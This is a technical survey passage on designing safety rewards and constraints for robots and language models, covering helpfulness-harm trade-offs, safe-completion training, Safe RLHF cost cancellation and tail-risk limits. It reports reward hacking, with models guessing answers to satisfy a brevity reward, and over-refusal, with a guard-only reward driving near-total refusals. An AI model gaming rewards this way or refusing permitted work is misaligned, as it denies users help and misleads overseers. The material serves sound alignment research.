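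A denser signal can help a model learn without changing where it settles. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads the cost of a failure over the steps that led to it, and proves that the best policy stays the same as long as every policy's expected total cost is unchanged. A buffer can widen the margin because it changes those totals by assigning cost to outputs that break no rule.

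To find a suitable buffer automatically, He and colleagues used a small neural network of 41 parameters as an extra cost. They trained robots with many versions of this network and kept those that led to the fewest violations. The selected cost mostly penalized being near a hazard. It brought violations to zero for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in the original task and in three others, though the robots earned less reward. A hand-made buffer reaching to three times the normal margin also removed the violations, but it reduced reward more. In the original task, the combined cost never reached zero even though the real violations did, so the robots still entered the buffer but stopped short of the hazard. Hao's experiment examines the same idea more closely with newer tools, but it isn't a replication because it uses a different task and no cost budget.

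### When caution stops the robot

Penalizing a robot too heavily for entering a safety buffer can keep it from doing its job. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones with a penalty that rises as a drone approaches an obstacle and levels off deep inside it. They compared fixed penalty weights with a weight that adjusts itself during training. The table shows the 5th percentile of clearance, so 95% of flights kept at least that distance. A negative value means the drone's center entered an obstacle.

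| Penalty weight | Flights with a collision | Clearance | Flights that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.2% | −0.66 m | 100% |
| 16 | 8.7% | −0.04 m | 67.9% |
| 32 | 0.3% | +0.08 m | 19.4% |
| Adjustable | 0.4% | +0.02 m | 100% |

With a fixed weight of 4, the drones flew straight through the obstacles and collided on nearly every flight, and with a fixed weight of 32, most failed to reach the goal. Yet the adjustable weight ended at 2.29, lower than either. The toy model suggests an explanation. When a penalty levels off, a policy can settle either near the threshold or far past it. The adjustable weight started at 8, so it may have pushed the drones to the safe side early on, and a lower weight was then enough to keep them there.

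A wide margin can also hurt performance in a new setting. Drones trained with an earlier fixed-penalty method kept a clearance of 0.67 m and reached every goal in the standard test. In scenes with twice as many obstacles and narrower gaps, they reached only 58.3% of the goals, compared with 99.0% for the drones of Tan and colleagues, which had trained to fly closer to obstacles. The wide-margin drones also cut deeper into obstacles in these scenes. But a wide margin helped Hao's arm with larger pillars, so the right margin depends on how deployment will differ from training.

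Other studies report similar trade-offs. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) warns that large collision penalties can make robots freeze in dense crowds. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks in a 3D game, the balance between reward and cost depended heavily on the penalty weight. With an adjustable weight, Tomilin and colleagues found that the reward fell much more when they lowered the cost budget from 25 to 15 than it rose when they raised the budget from 25 to 35. The toy model has the same pattern. Cutting violations from 15% to 10% takes 0.25 units of extra distance, but cutting them from 10% to 5% takes 0.36.

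A robot can even get a low cost by barely moving. In a racing task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), no trained policy completed the route, and average cost rose with distance traveled (a correlation of 0.98). The lower costs therefore mostly reflected less driving. A language model that refuses everything would also have few violations, so the violation rate needs to be read alongside the share of harmless tasks completed.

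### Choosing between kinds of violation

The toy model uses a single value of $k$ for how much helpfulness the policy gives up by being careful, but this amount differs between prompts. With a flat penalty of 10 and a spread of 1, the violation rate is 2.1% if $k$ is 0.5 and 12% if $k$ is 2. Using the same penalty for all prompts therefore leaves the most violations on the prompts where crossing the threshold is most useful.

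More importantly, the toy policy can only shift its average. The bell curve then determines the split between shallow and deep violations, and deep ones are rarer under every penalty compared here. A real policy can learn to favor one kind of violation over another, and in the earlier example, full harmful help scored better than the minor leak under the pass/fail penalty. If a real policy had a violation rate of 4.8%, all of those violations could therefore be full harmful help.

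## Combining the harm signal with helpfulness

Whether a violation increases the total reward, and which kind increases it most, depends on how training combines the harm signal with the reward for helpfulness. Four ways of combining them are common. In the formulas, $h$ is a reply's helpfulness and $s$ is its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A reply with $s = 1$ breaks no rule, and a reply's harm is $1 - s$.

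| Rule | Reward | How much helpfulness buys how much harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | $h - \lambda(1-s)$ | $0.1\lambda$ more helpfulness pays for 0.1 more harm, in any reply |
| Multiply | $h \cdot s$ | about 1% more helpfulness pays for a 1% lower safety score |
| Gate | $h$ if the reply breaks no rule, otherwise 0 | no amount pays for a violation |
| Constrain | $h - \lambda(1-s)$, with $\lambda$ adjusted during training | the price moves until average harm meets the budget |

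The next table applies the rules with a fixed trade-off between harm and helpfulness to four replies to a harmful request, with $\lambda = 0.8$ for subtraction. A redirection declines the harmful part and offers safe alternatives.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Subtract | Multiply | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirection | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
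| Mild violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction penalizes harm at the same rate everywhere. The mild violation is 0.5 more helpful than the redirection and its penalty is only 0.4, so it gets a higher reward. Its reward would be lower than the redirection's if $\lambda$ were above 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, even the severe violation gets a higher reward than a curt refusal.

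Developers can also subtract a penalty for refusing. In *InvThink* (2025), the reward is 1 minus the highest risk score that a moderation service gives the reply in any category. One version subtracts 0.3 when the model refuses a prompt that a safety judge labels safe, so refusing such a prompt raises the reward only if it lowers the risk score by more than 0.3.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety penalizes harm more in helpful replies. A 0.1 drop in safety lowers the reward by 0.09 if the reply's helpfulness is 0.9, but by only 0.01 if it is 0.1. Adding an insult to a useless reply therefore barely lowers its reward. A curt refusal gets a reward of 0, the same as a severe violation, unless the helpfulness scorer gives refusals some credit.

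Multiplying helpfulness by a pass/fail safety score of 0 or 1 is equivalent to using a gate, because a response that fails receives no credit for helpfulness. Replacing the pass/fail score with a graded one removes the gate, so responses with mild violations receive partial credit.

A gate can also score violations below zero, so that an unhelpful refusal still scores higher than a violation. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains language models that search the web, gives unsafe replies a fixed negative score and scores safe ones by helpfulness. It also rewards or penalizes each search query, because searching tends to make replies more helpful but can make them riskier.

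Under a constraint, the developer sets a limit on average harm, and training finds the multiplier $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of harm. If the limit in the example is 0.1, the most helpful policy gives the redirection 80% of the time and the mild violation 20% of the time. The multiplier then settles at 1, where both replies have a net reward of 0.4. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the general case with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy then shifts probability towards replies with a high net reward.

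*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF, which uses a constraint, because training its reward model, cost model and language model takes a lot of memory and computing power. But the other rules also need scores for both helpfulness and harm, so they use less memory and computing power only if suitable scorers already exist.

### OpenAI's safe-completion training

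OpenAI multiplied the harm signal by a helpfulness score when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to comply or refuse based on the prompt's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates the weakness of that earlier approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

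Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which a reasoning model consults the safety policy and chooses one of three responses: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational details, or a refusal with alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score ranges from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for a compliant reply. The helpfulness score is high if the reply does what the user asked or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Without credit for indirect help, a good refusal would earn the same reward as a severe violation.

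OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model wrote four replies per prompt. A language model labeled each reply safe or unsafe and graded the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. OpenAI reported results separately for benign prompts, malicious prompts, and dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

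A controlled comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. A second comparison used two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. People who were not shown OpenAI's policy also compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit activity.

| Change with safe-completion training | Controlled pair | Production pair |
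|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts | about the same | 10 points higher |
| Helpfulness of safe replies to malicious prompts | more than 1 point higher | substantially higher |
| Replies that people rated safe | from 87% to 90% | from 85% to 90% |
| Replies that people rated clearly unsafe | down by 33% | down by 50% |
| People found the new model's reply more helpful | 53%, against 30% for the old | 56%, against 32% for the old |

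The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts probably comes mostly from better refusals. The grading scale gives 1 point for a curt refusal, 2 for safety education and 3 for useful alternatives, and the training reward also favored the higher-scoring kinds of reply.

In both pairs, safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less severe. A language model graded the harm in unsafe replies as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were graded moderate or high (3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two versions were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful.

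A lower share of severe failures can be misleading, because the share also falls when a model produces more mild violations. If 4 of a model's 10 unsafe replies are severe and it then produces 10 more mild ones, the severe share falls from 40% to 20%, but the model is no safer. This doesn't explain GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe replies to the biorisk prompts than o3 did. The number of moderate and high failures therefore fell by a larger proportion than their share of unsafe replies did.

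In the controlled pair, the safe-completion version did worse than the refusal version in one area, producing slightly more violations on malicious prompts about illicit activity. OpenAI thinks these extra violations were probably mild. They could have come from a reward that gives credit for mild violations, or from training the model to say more when it declines.

None of these results isolates the effect of grading. The models in the production pair differ in architecture, training data and general ability. In the controlled pair, those were held constant, but the whole method of safety training differed, including the examples, the kinds of response, the reward for indirect help and the safety score. To test grading alone, OpenAI would have to train another version by the same method, with the safety score rounded to 0 or 1.

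### The price of a mild violation

A mild violation can earn a higher reward than a good redirection even when both scorers work as intended. In the example, the violation earns $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and the redirection earns $0.4 \times 1 = 0.40$. With a pass/fail label, the violation would earn 0.

In general, a violation with helpfulness $h_v$ beats a safe reply with helpfulness $h_r$ if $h_v s > h_r$, so the break-even safety score is

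$$s^* = \frac{h_r}{h_v}$$

For the two replies above, this is $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$. A violation that scores higher than that is worth committing. The break-even score depends on how good the safe alternative is:

| Helpfulness of the best safe reply | Break-even safety score for a violation with helpfulness 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 |

The incentive for mild violations is therefore strongest when a safe reply can offer little help. This is often true of malicious requests, where a violation may also do the most damage. Giving more credit for good redirections raises the break-even score, which is another reason to reward indirect help.

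A developer can also make the safety score count for more. Squaring it would lower the mild violation's reward to $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$ and raise the break-even score to 0.67. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which improves a chatbot's safety by adjusting its prompts rather than retraining it, combines a weighted product of quality and safety with a gate that gives no reward to any reply with a critical safety violation.

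The comparison with a pass/fail label assumes that the scorer catches the violation. If it misses half of such violations, they earn 0.9 when missed and 0 when caught, which averages to the same 0.45. The redirection earns more on average only if the pass/fail scorer catches more than 56% of them. For the same reason, a safety score of 0.5 that means a 50% chance of being safe gives the same average reward as a pass/fail gate. The graded score changes the incentive for mild violations only when it measures something other than uncertainty about whether the response is safe.

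### When a severe violation costs no more than a mild one

A flat penalty has the opposite problem, which the economist George Stigler (1974) describes for criminal law in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If the punishment for minor assault is death, the law gives an attacker no further reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Stigler calls the missing incentive marginal deterrence and argues that the expected punishment has to rise with the expected gain from the crime.

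The four rules differ in how they meet this condition. In the example, the severe violation is 0.1 more helpful than the mild one. If training subtracts the same penalty from both, the severe violation earns 0.1 more, however large the penalty is. A gate that gives both 0 removes this advantage but doesn't reward the model for making a violation milder. Multiplying by a graded safety score gives 0.45 for the mild violation and 0 for the severe one. Subtracting a graded penalty works only if its weight $\lambda$ is above 0.2, because the severe violation has 0.5 more harm and 0.1 more helpfulness.

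Stigler treats the expected punishment as the size of the punishment times the chance of receiving it. A flat penalty can therefore still deter severe violations more than mild ones if the scorer catches them more often. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the scorer catches 60% of mild violations and 95% of severe ones. The expected penalties are 0.60 and 0.95, and the difference of 0.35 outweighs 0.1 of helpfulness. But an obvious insult may be easier to catch than subtle technical help with a weapon, and the flat penalty would then favor the worse violation even more.

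Stigler also notes that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence. If a scorer wrongly flags 20% of safe replies, the extra expected penalty for a mild violation falls from 0.60 to 0.40, because the model can be penalized even when its reply is safe.

Grading only the failures can solve both problems. If a safe reply's reward is its helpfulness score and a violation's reward ranges from −0.1 to −1 depending on severity, no violation gets a higher reward than a safe reply, and worse violations always get lower rewards. However, the reward then drops sharply at the threshold, so the threshold has to be reliable. If a scorer wrongly places a very helpful reply just beyond it, the reward would fall from 0.9 to −0.1.

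### Pass/fail rewards with and without helpfulness

Training can avoid blanket refusals without a graded harm signal. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team used its three-class safety classifier to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with two different rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if the classifier rated both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 if it rated either one "controversial" or unsafe.

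The hybrid reward added a model that scores helpfulness. A safe reply that wasn't a refusal earned its helpfulness score. Refusals earned at most −5 and unsafe replies at most −10, so unsafe replies typically received a flat penalty that was larger than the one for refusing.

The team trained both versions on harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, and removed prompts for which the eight sampled replies were all safe or all unsafe. In the test, two other models judged safety, so that the trained model couldn't score well just by exploiting the classifier used in training.

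| Mode and training reward | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning: before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| With written reasoning: before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

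The guard-only reward scored refusals no higher than safe answers, but refusing was the most reliable way to pass and carried no penalty. Safety scores can therefore lead to over-refusal even when all safe replies score the same. The hybrid reward penalized refusals of harmful prompts too, so the model had to learn to reply safely without refusing.

The hybrid version was about 2 points less safe than the guard-only version with WildGuard as the judge, but 13 to 16 points less safe with Qwen3-235B as the judge. Effects on other abilities were mixed. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the hybrid reward raised its win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 13.7% to 16.6%, but lowered its score on a difficult science test from 55.9% to 51.2%.

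Some developers avoid deciding how much helpfulness can make up for harm by using different rewards for different prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* scores replies to harmful prompts by safety and replies to harmless ones by helpfulness, and reports that this gave a better balance between safety and refusals than a single preference score for all prompts. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for harm in a reply to a prompt labeled harmful. But if someone labels a harmful prompt as harmless, the reward doesn't penalize harmful help.

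*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) bases its safety reward on little more than whether the prompt is labeled harmful and whether the reply contains a refusal phrase. The model earns points for refusing a harmful prompt and loses points for refusing a harmless one. It earns a smaller reward for writing its safety reasoning and answer in the right format. Replies to harmless prompts earn a bonus if they are more helpful than average. Training produced large improvements in fewer than 200 steps.

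| Model | Successful jailbreaks on WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered | Change in school math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | from 31.6% to 6.4% | from 88.9% to 91.3% | +4.4 points |
| Llama3.2-3B | from 14.0% to 2.4% | from 88.9% to 91.3% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | from 27.1% to 0.3% | from 96.3% to 93.1% | +2.9 points |

These results show that a very simple pass/fail reward can work well when harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart. Training on harmless prompts was important because it penalized unnecessary refusals, which the Qwen team's guard-only reward did not do. The test is less convincing for ambiguous requests, because on a harmful prompt the AlphaAlign reward counts both a safe overview and full harmful help as failures to refuse. Before using a separate safety classifier, the test also applied the refusal check from training, which may have favored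 models trained to use the phrases it looks for.

Pass/fail rewards can be added together too, but their values must be chosen carefully. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a safe reply to a harmful prompt 1.5 points. For harmless prompts with alarming words, they give 0.5 points for safety and 1 for answering. An answer that the safety classifier flags therefore earns 1 point, twice as much as a refusal. This makes sense if the flag is a false alarm, but it also rewards any real violation on these prompts. They set the reward to 0 if the model invents a safety rule instead of looking it up.

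With this reward and a modified GRPO, Qwen3-4B's average safety rose from 96.0% after supervised training to 98.9%, while unnecessary refusals fell from 16.3% to 6.0%. Qwen3Guard supplied the safety reward and also scored the tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

### How normalization changes the price

The trade-offs above apply to the raw rewards, but GRPO removes the scale of the rewards in each group. If all the replies are equally helpful, the weight $\lambda$ on a subtracted penalty cancels, so $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10$ produce the same update. If helpfulness varies, the weight affects the balance between the two scores, but once the penalty dominates, raising the weight further hardly changes the update.

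This can lead a model to learn to earn an easy reward at the expense of a harder one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve math problems, with an extra pass/fail reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| How training combined the rewards | Problems solved in four tries | Average length in tokens |
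|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Reward only if both correct and brief | 21.9% | 9 |
| Adjusting multiplier | 22.2% | 9 |
| Gate, with brevity counted only for correct answers | 58.1% | 175 |

Under every rule except the gate, the model learned to guess an answer without showing any work. Reducing the weight of brevity didn't help because, when no answer in a group is correct, rewards of 0 and 0.1 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Requiring both correctness and brevity didn't help either, because a long correct solution earned nothing and a short guess was sometimes right.

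A model can easily be safe by refusing, much as it can easily be brief by guessing, so safety training may have the same problem. But a developer can't simply copy the gate that worked for brevity, which gave a correct but long answer half the maximum reward. If helpfulness replaced correctness and safety replaced brevity, a helpful answer that committed a violation would also earn half the maximum.

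Multiplying reward terms instead of adding them offers some protection against rewarding replies that fail at the task. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of combining a length term with the task reward. An added term rewards shorter replies even when every reply earns the same task reward, while a multiplied term matters only to the extent that a reply also earns task reward. Adding the term lowered task performance at every weight tried, while multiplying let it keep improving. The experiments concern length, but the same calculation applies to a safety score, which can reward a refusal that helps nobody if it is added but not if it is multiplied.

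Another problem with constraints is that the multiplier responds to the scorer's average rather than the real amount of harm. With a budget of 0.05, if the scorer's average is 0.04 too high, the multiplier keeps rising until real harm falls to 0.01. If the average is 0.06 too high, the multiplier keeps rising even when there is no harm. If it is 0.04 too low, the model can stay within the budget with real harm of 0.09.

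*Safety as a Budget* (2026) found both problems, the biased scorer and the canceled multiplier, when training models that take images and text. To fix them, it labels a few hundred replies from training, uses them to correct the scorer's average, and calculates the advantages in a way that preserves the multiplier. With these changes, harm on new prompts was 4.8%, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO, and was lower in every repetition of the experiment.

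## Counting violations in the training objective and in reports

Even with an accurate scorer, a limit on average harm can't show how the harm is spread across replies. If policy A produces seven violations of severity 1 in 100 replies and policy B produces one of severity 7 in 100 replies, both have an average harm of 0.07 per reply.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of violations | 7 | 1 |
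| Total severity | 7 | 7 |
| Worst violation | 1 | 7 |

Policy B has fewer violations, policy A has a less severe worst case, and their total severity is the same. In training, the cost assigned to each violation determines what the budget limits. If every violation costs 1, the budget limits frequency. Policy B meets a budget of 0.02 per reply and policy A exceeds it, and policy B would still meet it if its one violation were ten times as bad. If the cost equals the severity, the budget limits total severity. Both policies meet a budget of 0.07, and both exceed a budget of 0.05. A developer who considers policy B worse has to give level 7 more than seven times the cost of level 1, or limit something other than the average.

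In tasks with many steps, a 0/1 cost usually counts violating steps rather than violating runs. If one run in 100 contains 50 violating steps, the average cost is 0.5 per run. The average is also 0.5 if 50 of the 100 runs contain one violating step each, but then 50% of the runs are unsafe instead of 1%.

### How safe replies cancel violations

An average can hide more than the spread if safe replies have negative costs, as they do in Safe RLHF. Training there only requires that

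$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

where $C(x,y)$ is the cost of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. If nine replies cost −2 and one costs +10, the average is −0.8 and the policy meets the limit. If only positive costs count, the average is 1.0 and the policy fails. Extra caution on the safe replies also makes room for worse violations. If the nine safe replies cost −3 instead, the violation could cost +20 and the average would still be −0.7.

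This cancellation can't happen with a pass/fail cost or a severity scale that starts at 0, because safe replies then can't have negative costs that offset violations. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) identified the problem in Safe RLHF in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and named it "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with its positive part, $\max(C, 0)$, and requires the average to be zero. Since no term can be negative, the average is zero only if no reply is a violation.

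RePO works in three steps:

1. It divides each batch of replies into safe and unsafe ones.
2. It uses the safe replies only to improve helpfulness, and the unsafe ones to balance helpfulness against cost.
3. It raises the penalty weight in proportion to the average positive cost, up to a cap.

The weight never falls, whereas in Safe RLHF it falls whenever the average cost is below the limit, even if some replies are still unsafe.

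Peng and colleagues tested this on two small language models, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table shows the average cost, the share of replies with a cost of 0 or less, and the share that GPT-4o judged safe in a separate test.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
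| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF was far below the cost limit, yet the cost model rated 23% of its replies unsafe. RePO reduced that share to under 9%, and helpfulness rose slightly.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from ignoring negative costs. The same cost model supplied the training signal and scored the first test, although GPT-4o ranked the methods in the same order. For Alpaca, the Safe RLHF version was an existing published model. For Llama, Peng and colleagues trained both versions but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF.

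The training logs give more direct evidence of cancellation. In one experiment, the average cost was below zero from the start, although nearly half the replies were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost then did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies.

RePO depends heavily on where the zero point is. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF cost model flagged most safe replies as harmful. Counting only positive costs would therefore penalize those replies too, with nothing to offset the mistake.

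Violations can also cancel out over time. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a common measure that adds up each training episode's expected cost minus the budget. If the budget is 10 and the policy alternates between expected costs of 5 and 15, the sum stays near zero, even though every second episode is over budget. "Hard" violation adds up only the amounts over budget. The paper's algorithm keeps this sum at zero throughout training, with high probability, if it starts with a policy known to be safe. But the budget applies to an episode's expected cost, so a single unlucky run can still exceed it.

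### Limits other than the average

Developers can limit several other quantities, and only some of them require a graded signal.

| Limit on | Requirement | Signal needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | average cost within the limit for every prompt separately | either |
| Each reply | no reply over the threshold | pass/fail |
| Worst tail | average cost of the worst few percent within a limit | graded |
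| Whole distribution | no severity level reached more often than by a reference model | graded, but only the order matters |
| Chance of a violation | probability of any violation within a limit | pass/fail |
| Worst moment | highest value during a run at or below zero | graded to show the margin |

A limit for each prompt stops safe replies to harmless questions from offsetting violations on other prompts. Replies to the same prompt can still offset each other if harm scores can be negative. A limit for each reply prevents both, but a language model that samples its words gives almost any reply some small probability, so training can approach this limit but rarely meet it exactly. A pass/fail label is enough to state the limit, though a graded score also gives the training program a measure of how far a reply exceeds it.

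**The worst tail.** A tail limit applies to the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of replies, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the two policies above, it gives:

| Worst share | Severity: A | Severity: B | Pass/fail: A | Pass/fail: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When replies are scored by severity, the average over a small fraction $\alpha$ of the worst replies shows that policy B's violation is worse. With pass/fail labels (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), that average gives no information beyond the violation rate $p$. If $p$ is below $\alpha$, the average equals $p/\alpha$, so limiting it to 0.5 in the worst 5% of replies means limiting the violation rate to 2.5%.

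*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models with CVaR. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), this approach maximizes the average reward of the worst replies to each prompt, after a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It uses a single reward rather than a separate cost, so the worst replies may include poor ones as well as harmful ones. Focusing on a small share of replies also requires many samples, since the worst 5% of 20 replies is one reply.

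*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) introduces RAD, a method that compares the new model's whole cost distribution, not just its average cost, with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model should be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. This is equivalent to comparing the number of replies at each severity level or worse, so the spacing between levels doesn't matter. In the paper's experiments, RAD made models more robust to violations than average-cost training did, with competitive helpfulness. However, if the reference model commits many severe violations, RAD allows the new model to commit as many.

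*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes language models under chance constraints, which limit the probability of an outcome. With one reply per prompt, limiting the chance of a violation is the same as capping the average of a score that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A developer with severity labels can set several limits, for example 2% for any violation and 0.1% for a severe one. Policy B would exceed the second limit.

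*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) caps a different probability, the chance that training returns a model whose expected cost is over the limit. This guards against a model that meets the limit on the available data only by luck. Low-cost responses can still cancel out high-cost ones, because the limit applies to the average cost.

### Tracking the worst moment

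For a robot that must never hit an obstacle, the closest approach during a run matters more than the total. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that learn to predict the worst moment still to come. They can use a signed distance $g$, which is negative outside the obstacle, zero at its surface and positive inside. If nothing is random, the worst value from step $t$ onward is

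$$V_t = \max\big(g_t,\; V_{t+1}\big)$$

Working backwards through an invented run of five steps gives:

| Step | Signed distance | Worst value from here on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The value at step 1 already shows that the robot is heading for a collision 0.2 units deep. The sum of the distances is −6.3, so a limit of zero on the total would accept this run. Safer steps offset the collision in the sum, but they can't offset it in the maximum. The maximum also shows near misses, since a run whose closest approach was 0.4 units would have a value of −0.4. A pass/fail signal would show only whether the robot hit the obstacle.

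When outcomes are random, safe runs can cancel out violations in the average. If the worst value is −1 in 90 runs and +5 in 10 runs, the average is −0.4, even though one run in ten ends in a collision. Ganai and colleagues describe a version for random settings that replaces the distance with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The average of the worst values is then the probability that a run ever violates the rule, which is 0.1 here. The graded signal is therefore better for measuring a run's margin, while the pass/fail signal is better for measuring how often runs fail.

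These methods matter for language models mainly when the models act as agents over many steps. If a reply gets a single score at the end, its worst score and its total score are the same. Text also has no obvious equivalent of distance to an obstacle, so a developer would need a scorer whose values below the threshold accurately show how close an action is to breaking the rule.

### A budget of zero

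In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive cost budget makes no sense when any violation is catastrophic. They require the probability of any violation during a run to be zero. If costs are never negative, this is the same as requiring an expected cost of zero, so pass/fail and graded costs define the same set of acceptable policies. Grading can still affect how training reaches those policies.

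When the budget is zero, some methods reduce cost as fast as possible and neglect the task. SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available in a small step, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward.

The table compares methods on two simulated robot tasks, all with a budget of zero. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are the two methods from the AutoCost experiments, and CUP is another constrained method.

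| Task | Method | Average cost | Runs without a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | SB-TRPO | 18 | 68% | 2.4 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 42 | 47% | 2.8 |
| | CPO | 9.3 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Swimming under a speed limit | SB-TRPO | 0.87 | 98% | 49 |
| | CUP | 0.14 | 90% | 38 |

On the goal task, SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 is below 25, the usual limit on this benchmark, but a third of its runs contained a violation. On the swimming task, SB-TRPO had a higher average cost than CUP but fewer runs with a violation, much like policy B and policy A. Results varied widely between training runs, so the swimming result better illustrates how the two measures can rank methods differently than which method is safer.

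Wagner and colleagues also gave the older methods a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, those methods used the budget and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. Reward rose modestly on the harder tasks. Even with a budget of zero, no method was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks, so they recommend additional safeguards during deployment.

Besides the share of clean runs, they report a "safe reward", which counts the reward of any run with a violation as zero. This gives no credit for success through breaking the rule. It works less well when rewards are negative, because replacing a negative reward with zero raises the score. For example, CPO's reward on the goal task was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3.

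### Between counting and adding up

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid a running budget altogether. After a violation of size $c$, their method treats the run as continuing with probability

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$$

The robot doesn't stop, but the reward at that step and all later ones counts for less. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a violation of size 1 leaves 82% of the reward and one of size 5 leaves 37%. Training therefore favors policies that avoid violations, since each one reduces the reward still available.

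Suppose policies A and B now control robots. Under A, 7 runs in 100 reach a total cost of 1, while under B, one run in 100 reaches a total cost of 7. The table shows how much each policy lowers the average probability of continuing to the end of a run.

| $\lambda$ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.070% | 0.068% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 1.0% |

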